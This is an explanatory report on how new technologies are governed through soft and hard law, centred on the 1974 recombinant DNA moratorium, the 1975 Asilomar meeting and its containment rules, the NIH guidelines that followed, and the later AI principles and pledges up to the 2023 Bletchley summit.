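# AI governance from the 1975 Asilomar meeting to the 2023 Bletchley summit

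## How new technologies are governed with and without law

AI governance means all the ways people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence, by law or otherwise. For decades, researchers, professional societies and companies did most of this steering through meetings, lists of principles and promises. Governments first agreed on shared principles in 2019. Binding law came later. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by independent experts, judged it too early to assess in detail how the new laws would affect companies' handling of risk. Two meetings mark the start and end of the period this report covers. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to agree safety rules for genetic engineering. Governments and companies met at Bletchley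 Park, in England, in November 2023 to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models.

The 1975 Asilomar meeting was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. It entered AI's history because people who organised later meetings on AI chose it as a model. In February 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, met at the same conference centre. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it is a fine place for reflection, and partly for its symbolism. They limited the comparison, noting that the biologists had met under time pressure, during a pause in their research, whereas AI in 2009 was advancing steadily and, in the view of many of its scientists, disappointingly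 slowly. About five years later, in a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman simply stated that the panel had modelled its meeting on the 1975 one.

Katja Grace also studied the 1975 biologists' meeting in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Grace wanted to check whether the usual success story was true and what it might teach about AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, brought AI researchers to Asilomar and published the Asilomar AI Principles. Other fields used the 1975 model too, and *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) traces its use in synthetic biology, geoengineering and human gene editing. Some AI researchers had discussed the dangers of their work before the biologists met. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (2023) documents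 a conference on the subject at Villa Serbelloni, in Italy, on 11–15 June 1972. It is therefore an open question whether the events from 1972 to 2023 form one line of descent or whether later writers joined them into a story. Answering it would take evidence of influence at each step, since the order of the dates does not show that one event led to the next.

### Terms

*Governance* is the broadest term and covers more than law. A speed limit, a speed bump and an insurer's surcharge for careless drivers all slow traffic, but only the speed limit is a law. A *norm* is a shared expectation about how members of a group should act, which the group itself mostly maintains. For example, people waiting for a bus form a queue and glare at anyone who pushes in.

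*Hard law* consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that bind those they cover. A seat-belt law is an example, because the police can fine a driver who ignores it. *Soft law* consists of stated expectations of conduct that a government cannot directly enforce, such as principles, guidelines and pledges. A health ministry's advice on how much alcohol to drink in a week is soft law.

*Self-regulation* means rules that people or companies make and apply to their own work, as when the film industry rates its own films by age. A *moratorium* is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work, as when fishing crews leave a scallop bed alone for a season while they count the stock. *Soft law 2.0*, an overview of AI programmes from researchers at Arizona State University, classes a voluntary moratorium as a form of soft law.

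Soft law and self-regulation overlap, but governments write soft law too. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, points out in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that more than a dozen governments have issued guidelines for driverless cars. In Marchant's view, sceptics who do not trust technology companies to police themselves often overlook the role of governments in soft law.

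Hard and soft law also differ by degree. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an arrangement hard when its terms are precise and legally binding and a third party, such as a court, has the authority to interpret and apply them. An arrangement can be strong in one respect and weak in another. A treaty may be legally binding but too vaguely worded for any member to break. A company may make a precise promise, such as to run a particular test before every product release, and remain free to drop it at any time.

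### The pacing problem

The usual argument for soft law starts from the speed of technological change. Marchant's Carnegie Council essay describes the *pacing problem*, in which a fast-developing technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The mismatch is large in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

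The same review gives an example of how a rule can become outdated. Some governments decide that an AI model needs extra precautions if its training used more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance after training by letting it use more computation when it answers a question. A model can thus become more capable without crossing the training threshold.

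Lawmakers lack knowledge as well as speed, so faster legislatures would not remove the difficulty. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the pacing problem with a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, governments can still change its course but do not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the resulting choice as between "reckless action" and "paralysis".

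Soft law makes it possible to act early and correct mistakes later. *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) lists its advantages: an organisation can adopt or revise a code without formal rulemaking, several groups can try different codes at once, and a code can apply across national borders and cover concerns outside any one agency's remit. The US Department of Transportation took this approach to driverless cars, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours soft law, noted the release of a third version of the department's guidelines. Soft law was applied to other technologies before AI, and *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) draws on its earlier use in environmental technology, nanotechnology, information technology and the life sciences.

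The argument that law is too slow applies best to detailed statutes. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that when facts change faster than legislators or agencies can react, courts applying broadly worded statutes or long-standing common-law doctrines will typically respond sooner. Governments can also be slow by choice. Marchant's list of obstacles to AI regulation includes their reluctance to hold back innovation while they compete with other countries. He also recalls people insisting, some fifteen years before the 2021 essay, that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it. Fifteen years is long enough to pass a statute, so a lack of political will probably explains as much as a lack of time. Blue and Hogan cite critics who go further and regard ethical principles as a way for industry to sidestep regulation.

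### Why people follow rules that no court enforces

Marchant advocates soft law but concedes its central weakness, which is that responsible developers comply and others do not. Vague wording makes compliance hard to measure, and a published code can give the impression that somebody has dealt with a problem when nobody has. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant report that only about 30 per cent of the AI programmes they collected publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation. Where soft law does work, somebody can usually withhold something that the people it covers want or impose something they fear.

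Research funding is the clearest case. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government funder of medical research, turned the safety rules from the 1975 meeting into guidelines for its grants. Under NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an institution that breaks the current guidelines may lose its NIH funding for such research or need prior approval for its recombinant DNA projects. According to NIH's *Public Health Security*, the guidelines cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH support for it, including projects that NIH does not fund. This coverage gives a university a reason to supervise privately funded laboratories on its campus, but it does not extend to companies that take no NIH money.

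Journals can exert similar pressure, because researchers need to publish. In 2005 a committee of medical editors committed 12 journals to publishing a clinical trial only if its investigators had entered its design in a public registry before enrolling patients. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) counted 13,153 trials in that registry on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73 per cent. *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), written by the editors themselves, put the total at over 40,000 by April 2007. The timing leaves little doubt that the editors' demand caused most of the jump. It did less to improve the quality of the entries. Companies left the field for the main outcome blank in 24 per cent of the 2,670 studies they registered between those dates in 2005.

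Reputation is a looser incentive. A company that signs a code may win the trust of customers or officials, and risks losing it by publicly breaking the code. This incentive depends largely on whether others can see the breach, so *Soft law 2.0* recommends independent certification, rankings and labels.

Insurance and liability can give a voluntary rule some of the force of law. Marchant notes that some insurers made risk-management programmes a condition of cover for nanotechnology. In a negligence case, a company's failure to follow a respected industry standard can count as evidence that it did not take reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, could also act against a company for deceiving the public if it publicly commits to a code and then fails to keep it. It is uncertain how well these mechanisms would work for AI. The *International AI Safety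 Report 2026* warns that harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and that responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders and users.

Fear of legislation can lead a whole industry to regulate itself. American film studios adopted age ratings to escape government regulation after a Supreme Court ruling in 1968 allowed states and cities to keep certain books and films from children. Video-game makers later did the same. The Los Angeles Times' *Video Game Executives Aren’t Kidding Around With Ratings System* (1993) reported that a coalition of more than 100 companies had promised to rate their own games, hours before a Senate hearing on video-game violence. Senator Herbert Kohl warned the industry, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will." The industry's ratings board, the ESRB, opened on 16 September 1994, and the threat of regulation then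 receded, according to the board's own history, *Evolution, Expansion & Enforcement (or Lack Thereof)*. Once an industry regulates itself, the threat that prompted it to act can fade, and the rules then need some other support.

These incentives are weaker for AI companies. Analysts expected ratings to help the games business, but Marchant points out that following AI guidelines may mean giving up profit, for instance by forgoing ways to manipulate users. A developer that delays a model for further testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines pledges by leading AI companies, including those made to the White House in July 2023, and rates their institutional design the weakest of all the arrangements it compares, partly because companies revise their commitments unilaterally.

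### Six questions to ask of every stage

Six questions allow a comparison between events as outwardly different as a meeting of biologists and a summit of governments. The video-game agreement of 1993 illustrates the kind of answers to look for.

1. **What prompted it?** Senators were threatening to impose a mandatory federal rating system.
2. **Who got in?** The coalition consisted of companies. Consumer advocates criticised the industry at the hearing, from outside. Blue and Hogan report a similar complaint about the 1975 model, that experts settle the issues and the public defers to them.
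3. **What did they agree?** They agreed to develop a voluntary rating system, perhaps along the lines of the one for films.
4. **How specific was it?** Company officials gave few details of the method or of who would sit on a ratings board, and promised to work them out within a year. Loose terms are easy to accept and hard to break.
5. **What made people comply?** The companies wanted to head off legislation.
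6. **Who could check?** Once games carried ratings, any parent could compare the label with the game. Outsiders have a much harder time comparing an AI company's safety promises with its conduct, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist.

### Main events, 1972 to 2023

The entries from 1973 to 1976 concern genetic engineering, and all the others concern AI.

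| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1972 | Researchers discuss the social implications of machine intelligence at Villa Serbelloni, Italy |
| January 1973 | Biologists hold a first meeting at Asilomar on laboratory hazards |
| June 1973 | Scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids ask the US national academies to act on recombinant DNA |
| 1974 | A committee under the biochemist Paul Berg calls for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research |
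| February 1975 | The second and better-known Asilomar meeting agrees conditions for resuming the research |
| 1976 | NIH issues guidelines for the recombinant DNA research it funds |
| February 2009 | An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI meets at Asilomar |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI in Puerto Rico |
| 2016 | IEEE, an engineering society, launches an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems |
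| January 2017 | Participants at a Future of Life Institute conference agree the 23 Asilomar AI Principles |
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI principles |
| May 2019 | The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopts AI principles |
| June 2019 | The G20 group of large economies endorses principles drawn from the OECD's |
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
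| November 2021 | UNESCO's member states adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI |
| March 2023 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| October 2023 | The G7 governments publish a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
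| November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

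## The pause on genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting, 1973 to 1975

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of genetic experiment. In February 1975 about 130 scientists met at Asilomar and replaced most of that moratorium with safety rules. The technique they debated was only a few years old, and the rules were based closely on how it works.

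### Joining DNA from different organisms

A DNA molecule consists of two strands, each a long chain of four kinds of chemical unit, known as A, T, G and C. An A on one strand always pairs with a T on the other, and a G with a C. Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA molecules from two organisms and joining the pieces. They cut the DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to defend themselves against foreign DNA. Each restriction enzyme cuts only at a particular sequence of units.

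In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated EcoRI, a restriction enzyme that cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC, from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Boyer gave some to Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Boyer told Gitschier in *Wonderful Life* that Janet Mertz, one of Berg's graduate students, and Ronald Davis, an assistant professor, found the first evidence that the enzyme leaves "sticky" ends. EcoRI cuts the two strands at slightly different points, so each cut end has a short single-stranded tail with the sequence AATT. Because A pairs with T, any of these tails will stick to any other, whichever organism it came from. A second enzyme, ligase, then seals the join.

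The joined molecule is of little use until a living cell copies it. Biologists therefore attach the fragment they want to a *vector*, a piece of DNA that a cell will reproduce. The vector is usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome, or a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists mix the vector with bacteria treated so that some take it up. If the vector is a plasmid that also carries a gene for antibiotic resistance, the antibiotic kills the bacteria that did not take it up. Each survivor, or *host*, grows into a colony whose members all contain the same foreign fragment. Biologists call this cloning the fragment.

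By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had cloned frog DNA in *E. coli* with Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen. The bacteria also copied the frog genes into RNA, the first step towards making the proteins that genes encode. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that this experiment increased both fears and commercial hopes, because it suggested that bacteria could be used to manufacture the products of animal genes.

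### An experiment its planners gave up

The first alarm came two years earlier, before anybody had EcoRI. Berg wanted to know whether a virus could carry foreign genes into animal cells, and had chosen SV40, a monkey virus. Mertz's part was to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* so the bacteria would copy them for study. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object.

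He worried about combining this virus with this bacterium. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make cultured human cells look like tumour cells. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. A leaked chemical becomes more dilute as it spreads, but bacteria multiply, so a technician who swallowed a few altered cells might carry tumour genes home and pass them on. Swallowing some was quite possible. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes laboratories where people moved cultures by sucking them up a glass tube, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their lips. Many of the new molecular biologists had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs.

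Scientists also had reasons to think the danger was small. Some early batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40, and by 1973 scientists had found no change in the rate or type of cancer among several million recipients. The laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, colonised the human bowel poorly. But nobody had experience with a gut bacterium carrying tumour-virus genes, and evidence about the virus and the bacterium separately could not establish what the combination would do.

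Berg at first saw no real danger. He consulted other scientists and held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Fredrickson dates the decision to the autumn of 1971, and Yi to that winter. By then David Jackson, a colleague in Berg's laboratory, had joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube, by a more laborious method than EcoRI later allowed. Nobody in the laboratory put the product into a living cell. Mertz had her own doubts about genetic engineering and gave up the project. In 1972 she made similar molecules with EcoRI, then destroyed them in a steriliser.

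The researchers suspended the tumour-virus work because a colleague objected, though no funder or official had told them to stop. They could have ignored the objection, and they lost out by heeding it. Yi points out that the suspension left an opening for Boyer and Cohen, who used bacterial plasmids instead and later secured the patents.

Berg also organised the smaller Asilomar meeting of January 1973, on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists reviewed the evidence and found no known virus that caused cancer in people, but they disagreed about how much risk was tolerable. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for progress against cancer. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that he could not accept them so easily, since the people who died might have no connection with the research. Berg then had his own laboratory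 staff tested for antibodies to SV40. None was ill, but all had been exposed, which showed that ordinary laboratories protected their workers poorly from the viruses they handled.

### The 1973 letter and the 1974 moratorium

The question reached a wider group in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a closed research meeting in New Hampshire. Boyer told the audience that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and that *E. coli* had copied the result. Someone remarked that they could now combine any DNA. Two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the hazards.

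The chairs found half an hour on the last morning, when many participants had already left. Those still there agreed to ask the US National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine for an expert panel. They were more divided over whether to tell anyone else. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that only a slim majority favoured publicity, both in the room and when Singer and Söll consulted all the participants by post. *Science* printed the letter in September, in which Singer and Söll warned of hybrid plasmids or viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

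The academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Some were ready to urge a broad halt, while others felt that this would infringe scientists' right to choose their own experiments. They settled on a narrow one. In a letter made public on 18 July and printed in *Science* and *Nature*, they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

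- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have;
- linking DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They could not agree to halt the much larger class of experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, and asked only that scientists weigh these carefully. The deferral they did agree on was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The group also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and draft guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Watson signed the letter, and four more scientists added their names, including Boyer and Cohen, whose own line of work it restricted.

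Time's *DOOMSDAY* likened the appeal to one in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. The physicists continued their research and kept the results secret, whereas the biologists postponed the experiments themselves. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and Katja Grace, in a report for MIRI, both state that everyone observed the moratorium. The letter provided for no inspections, so the claim rests on the absence of any known breach. It is still plausible, because the field was small, its leading figures had signed, and the pause covered only a few types of experiment for a matter of months.

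Some funders and suppliers also helped with the pause. Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the experiments in the laboratories it funded. The British public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people. At least one commercial supplier shipped restriction enzymes with a notice that it had supplied them on the understanding that the customer would not use them for the deferred work.

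Scientists complied with the pause, but some resented it. *Nature* had dropped some words from its version of the letter, and the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson took it to forbid research he had been doing for years. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, quote the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" by collecting the first results and then asking everybody else to wait. The charge went too far, since the signatories had also bound themselves. But American laboratories did have a lead, and in November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer. Berg knew of the application and feared that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Few scientists in the field heard of it before the meeting.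 Robert Helling, a co-author who objected to being left off the patent, recalled raising it with Cohen at Asilomar and said Cohen refused to discuss it.

### Who came to Asilomar, and what they agreed not to discuss

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had the final say on the guest list. His organising committee consisted of himself, Singer, David Baltimore of MIT, Sydney Brenner of Cambridge and Richard Roblin of Harvard. Brenner was included because Berg, in his own word, "desperately" needed Europeans for the conclusions to carry weight outside the United States.

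Published attendance figures vary. Fredrickson mentions about 150 molecular biologists, and the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* mentions over 140. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, probably has the best count. It gives 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The 134 who were not journalists included four lawyers and a few scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric. The reporters could attend everything, on condition that they filed no stories until the end.

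The organisers had invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, others whom the session chairs chose, and experts on the hazards. Most of the people drafting the rules would therefore have to work under them. The organisers also invited one critic, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, a member of the activist group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested in his place. They considered another critic, Ethan Signer of MIT, who wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should control the direction of research, but did not invite him.

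In his opening remarks, Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and the military use of the technique. He said the first was so entangled with values and politics that it could obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. Berg later defended the narrow agenda by saying that such uses were still far off, while scientists were already planning experiments that might be hazardous. The limits also meant that the meeting would consider how to do the research but hardly consider whether to do it. In an open letter that participants received on the third day, Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

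### Four days of argument

The three working groups assigned to propose rules differed widely. Richard Novick's group, on plasmids and phages, wrote a long document in which it sorted experiments into six classes of hazard and said nobody should perform those in the last class for the time being. The group on animal viruses arrived without a draft and presented two pages written on the Sunday night. Most of its members thought existing National Cancer Institute rules for tumour viruses would be enough for the great majority of experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, dissented, wanting work with animal viruses to wait for safer vectors. A day later the group issued a unanimous revision that was much closer to his view.

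Novick's report annoyed many listeners. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that its recommendations would become fixed in law. Anderson asked for a show of hands from members of Novick's group who had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and the members had to admit that they had little experience. Then Watson called for an end to the moratorium, without the kind of restrictions the group had proposed. Singer asked him what had changed in the six months since he signed the letter.

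Brenner moved the discussion on by asking whether anyone believed that the work carried no hazard at all. That afternoon he led a session on what became known as *biological containment*. Until then, participants had mostly discussed physical barriers such as sealed rooms and filtered air. Brenner wanted to add bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would make an escape much less serious. The phage specialists in the audience worked late and had a design for a safer phage on paper by the morning. Researchers who disliked restrictions could now work on building safer organisms, with the prospect of easier rules once they had succeeded.

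On Wednesday afternoon the third group, which dealt with DNA from animals and other complex organisms, put all "shotgun" experiments in its highest class of hazard. In a shotgun experiment, a biologist cuts up an organism's entire DNA and clones the fragments without knowing what they contain. High-containment laboratories were scarce, so this ruling would have stopped many people from working.

The lawyers spoke that evening. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, told the scientists that the public paid for their research and would insist on a say in it. Alexander Capron, a law professor, described the highly technical programme as "counter-phobic behavior". People remembered the talk by Roger Dworkin, another law professor, who explained how courts might treat an accident. A scientist who worked carelessly or attempted a hazardous experiment without adequate protection could be liable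 for negligence. Under strict liability, a court could award damages without proof of carelessness. Because laboratories were workplaces, the Department of Labor could also regulate them under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and Dworkin mentioned in passing that the secretary of labor might have the final word on recombinant DNA. The idea of taking orders from the department came up several more times that evening.

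Fredrickson, who worked from the tapes and from interviews with participants, concludes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. Peterson finds that Dworkin's talk added to the momentum for required safety practices. The talk cannot have been the only cause, because the organisers had planned since September to present a statement on the last morning. Berg gave more credit to the idea of matching precautions to the estimated risk of each type of experiment, which let people accept limits on some work without accepting them on all of it. The two explanations are compatible, since the threat of outside control gave the scientists a reason to agree by Thursday on a graded scheme that most of them could accept.

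The organisers wrote through the night and handed out a draft on Thursday morning, with a deadline of noon. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner forced one by asking for a reaction to a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Hands went up all over the chapel where they were meeting. The participants then argued over the details for hours, voting on amendments by show of hands. When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the whole draft as a provisional statement.

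Nearly everyone voted in favour. One participant counted about four hands against, including those of Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, later said that they had also voted no, so there may have been five. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), a reporter who was present recalls Watson and Lederberg warning that regulating risks nobody could measure might bring police into the laboratory. The participants had been amending the draft aloud all morning, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. By agreement, the organisers then rewrote the draft to take account of the votes and of comments that arrived by post after the meeting. No participant outside the committee voted on the final wording, which was published in June.

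### What the Summary Statement required

The four-page *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) rests on two principles. Scientists should make containment an essential consideration when designing an experiment, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Larger cultures called for stricter containment than smaller ones.

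The organisers regarded biological barriers as the most significant means of limiting spread. These barriers were bacterial hosts that could not survive in natural environments, and vectors that could not pass to other cells and would grow only in specified hosts. Physical barriers and careful technique provided additional protection. A weakened host could justify a less elaborate laboratory, but researchers had to test the host rigorously before relying on it.

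The statement set out four levels of containment. Each level includes the laboratory measures of the levels above it in the table.

| Level | Type of experiment | Laboratory measures | Hosts and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; cotton-plugged or, preferably, mechanical pipettes; prompt disinfection of contaminated materials | No special requirement |
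| Low | New kinds of organism, where the evidence indicates no appreciable change in ecological behaviour, no significant increase in power to cause disease and no obstacle to treatment | No pipetting by mouth; access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work likely to create airborne droplets | Existing vectors allowed; safer hosts and vectors to replace them as they become available |
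| Moderate | A probability of creating an agent with significant potential to cause disease or ecological disruption | Transfers in safety cabinets; gloves for infectious materials; filters on vacuum lines; air pressure below that outside, so that air flows inwards | Only those with an appreciably impaired capacity to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Potential disease or ecological disruption that could be severe | Air locks; protective clothing, with changes and showers; treatment of exhaust air and of liquid and solid waste; all handling of agents in cabinets that burn or filter their exhaust | Only rigorously tested ones whose growth the laboratory can confine |

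The organisers then assigned types of experiment to the levels. Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature needed only minimal containment, unless there was a particular hazard. If the species did not ordinarily exchange genes, the work needed at least low containment. Experiments that made an established human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics needed moderate or high containment, depending on how virulent the organism was. For animal viruses, the general rule was moderate containment with weakened hosts and vectors.

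Some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, and scientists were to defer them. The organisers named three examples:

- cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms;
- cloning DNA that contains toxin genes;
- growing more than 10 litres of culture with recombinant DNA able to make products potentially harmful to people, animals or plants.

The Asilomar statement ended part of the pause that the 1974 letter had called for. Toxin genes remained off limits, but scientists could work on tumour-virus DNA and antibiotic resistance, the other main subjects of the moratorium, behind suitable barriers under the graded scheme. The statement also covered much that the letter had left to individual judgement, above all the cloning of animal DNA, so many researchers could resume one kind of work but faced new restrictions on another.

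### A worked example: random fragments of primate DNA

Suppose a biologist in mid-1975 wants to cut up a monkey's entire DNA and clone the fragments in *E. coli*. This is called a shotgun experiment, and nobody knows what any given fragment does.

The classification depended first on the source of the DNA. The organisers judged DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates, such as monkeys, more likely than DNA from other complex organisms to contain hidden viruses harmful to people. Their reason was a 1969 proposal by two researchers at the National Cancer Institute that all vertebrates might carry inherited viral genes able to cause cancer. Primate DNA was the most suspect, because a virus adapted to monkeys needs to change less to infect humans. The experiment therefore required a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside it. The same experiment with DNA from a frog,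 which is cold-blooded, required only the low level and the safest available host and vector, unless the animal made a dangerous product.

The requirement for a weakened host was harder to meet. Suitable bacteria and vectors were still under development, and the organisers expected them "in the near future". In practice, the moratorium had only just begun for this biologist, who had to wait for them even if the laboratory had all the right cabinets and filters.

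Suppose that the weakened host arrives and the cloning goes ahead. The biologist now has thousands of bacterial colonies, each with a different piece of monkey DNA, and has to keep every one under the same conditions until its fragment is completely characterised. What happens next depends on what the fragment proves to be:

1. If it is pure and contains no viral or other harmful sequence, the biologist may move it into an ordinary existing vector. The laboratory stays at the moderate level, but the weakened host is no longer compulsory.
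2. If the biologist uses one of the safer hosts and vectors once they are available, the same fragment may go down to a low-risk laboratory.
3. If it performs a known function and the biologist can judge it non-toxic, which includes having no potential to cause cancer, the low level is enough even with existing vectors.
4. If it turns out to contain a toxin gene, further cloning falls among the deferred experiments.

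A DNA fragment could thus drop from moderate to low containment without changing, because the level depended on what the scientist knew about it. This gave researchers a reason to study their material closely, since learning more about it let them work under cheaper and easier conditions. The initial risk levels were the weak point of the scale. The organisers admitted that early estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and they had no measurements to show that monkey DNA in a bacterium was more dangerous than frog DNA.

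### Revising the rules and checking compliance

For that reason they treated every classification as provisional, to be raised or lowered with experience. They recommended continuing reassessment through annual workshops, some of them international, and asked for research on basic questions that nobody could yet answer, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world and whether foreign DNA helps or hinders them. Molecular biologists did not usually do such studies, so they would need to work with specialists in infection and ecology. Those who developed safer hosts and vectors agreed to make them freely available. In each laboratory, the scientist in charge was to warn staff of the hazards before an experiment began, train them for emergencies and arrange periodic health checks.

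The published statement contained much less on enforcement. The organisers urged individual scientists to use it as a guide until national bodies wrote their own codes, and left each investigator to decide whether special circumstances called for a higher level. The draft of 27 February had contained one further section, suited mainly to American institutions, but the participants did not discuss it and the organisers left it out of the published version. In their separate report to the academy, Berg and colleagues wrote that a proposal for monitoring compliance would be useful and attached an outline of one.

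The gap mattered less in the United States, where the federal government provided most of the money for such research. On 28 February, the day after the vote, NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

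## What became of the Asilomar guidelines, and how they have been judged

The day after the Asilomar vote, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) adopted interim rules that stayed in force for about sixteen months. During that time the committee, most of whose members were biomedical researchers, turned the scientists' four-page statement into a detailed code. It met in La Jolla, California, in December 1975 to match types of experiment with levels of containment, and NIH issued the result as its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

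The guidelines kept the main ideas of the Asilomar statement. They ranked laboratories from P1, with the lightest precautions, to P4, with the heaviest, and used weakened organisms as a further barrier. The big change was that universities could lose their NIH grants if they ignored the guidelines. Each university also had to run its own biohazards committee. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, and some non-governmental funders also required them, according to Katja Grace's report for MIRI. Because NIH paid for most of the research, almost every academic biologist in the field in the United States had to comply.

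### Two codes in Europe

Western Europe had no funder as dominant as NIH, but the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading biologists, set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in January 1976. At its first meeting, the committee proposed that Western European countries other than Britain adopt the coming American guidelines.

Cassata and de Chadarevian find the reasons in the committee's minutes and letters. Everyone's estimates of the risk were largely guesswork, so a separate European code would have had no better foundation than the American one. Members also feared falling behind American laboratories if Europe's rules were stricter. They described the NIH guidelines as "the upper limit of stringency necessary", and one member, Charles Weissmann, wrote to NIH a few days later to argue against any tightening. The science journalist Nicholas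 Wade called EMBO's influence on the American draft a kind of "veto power".

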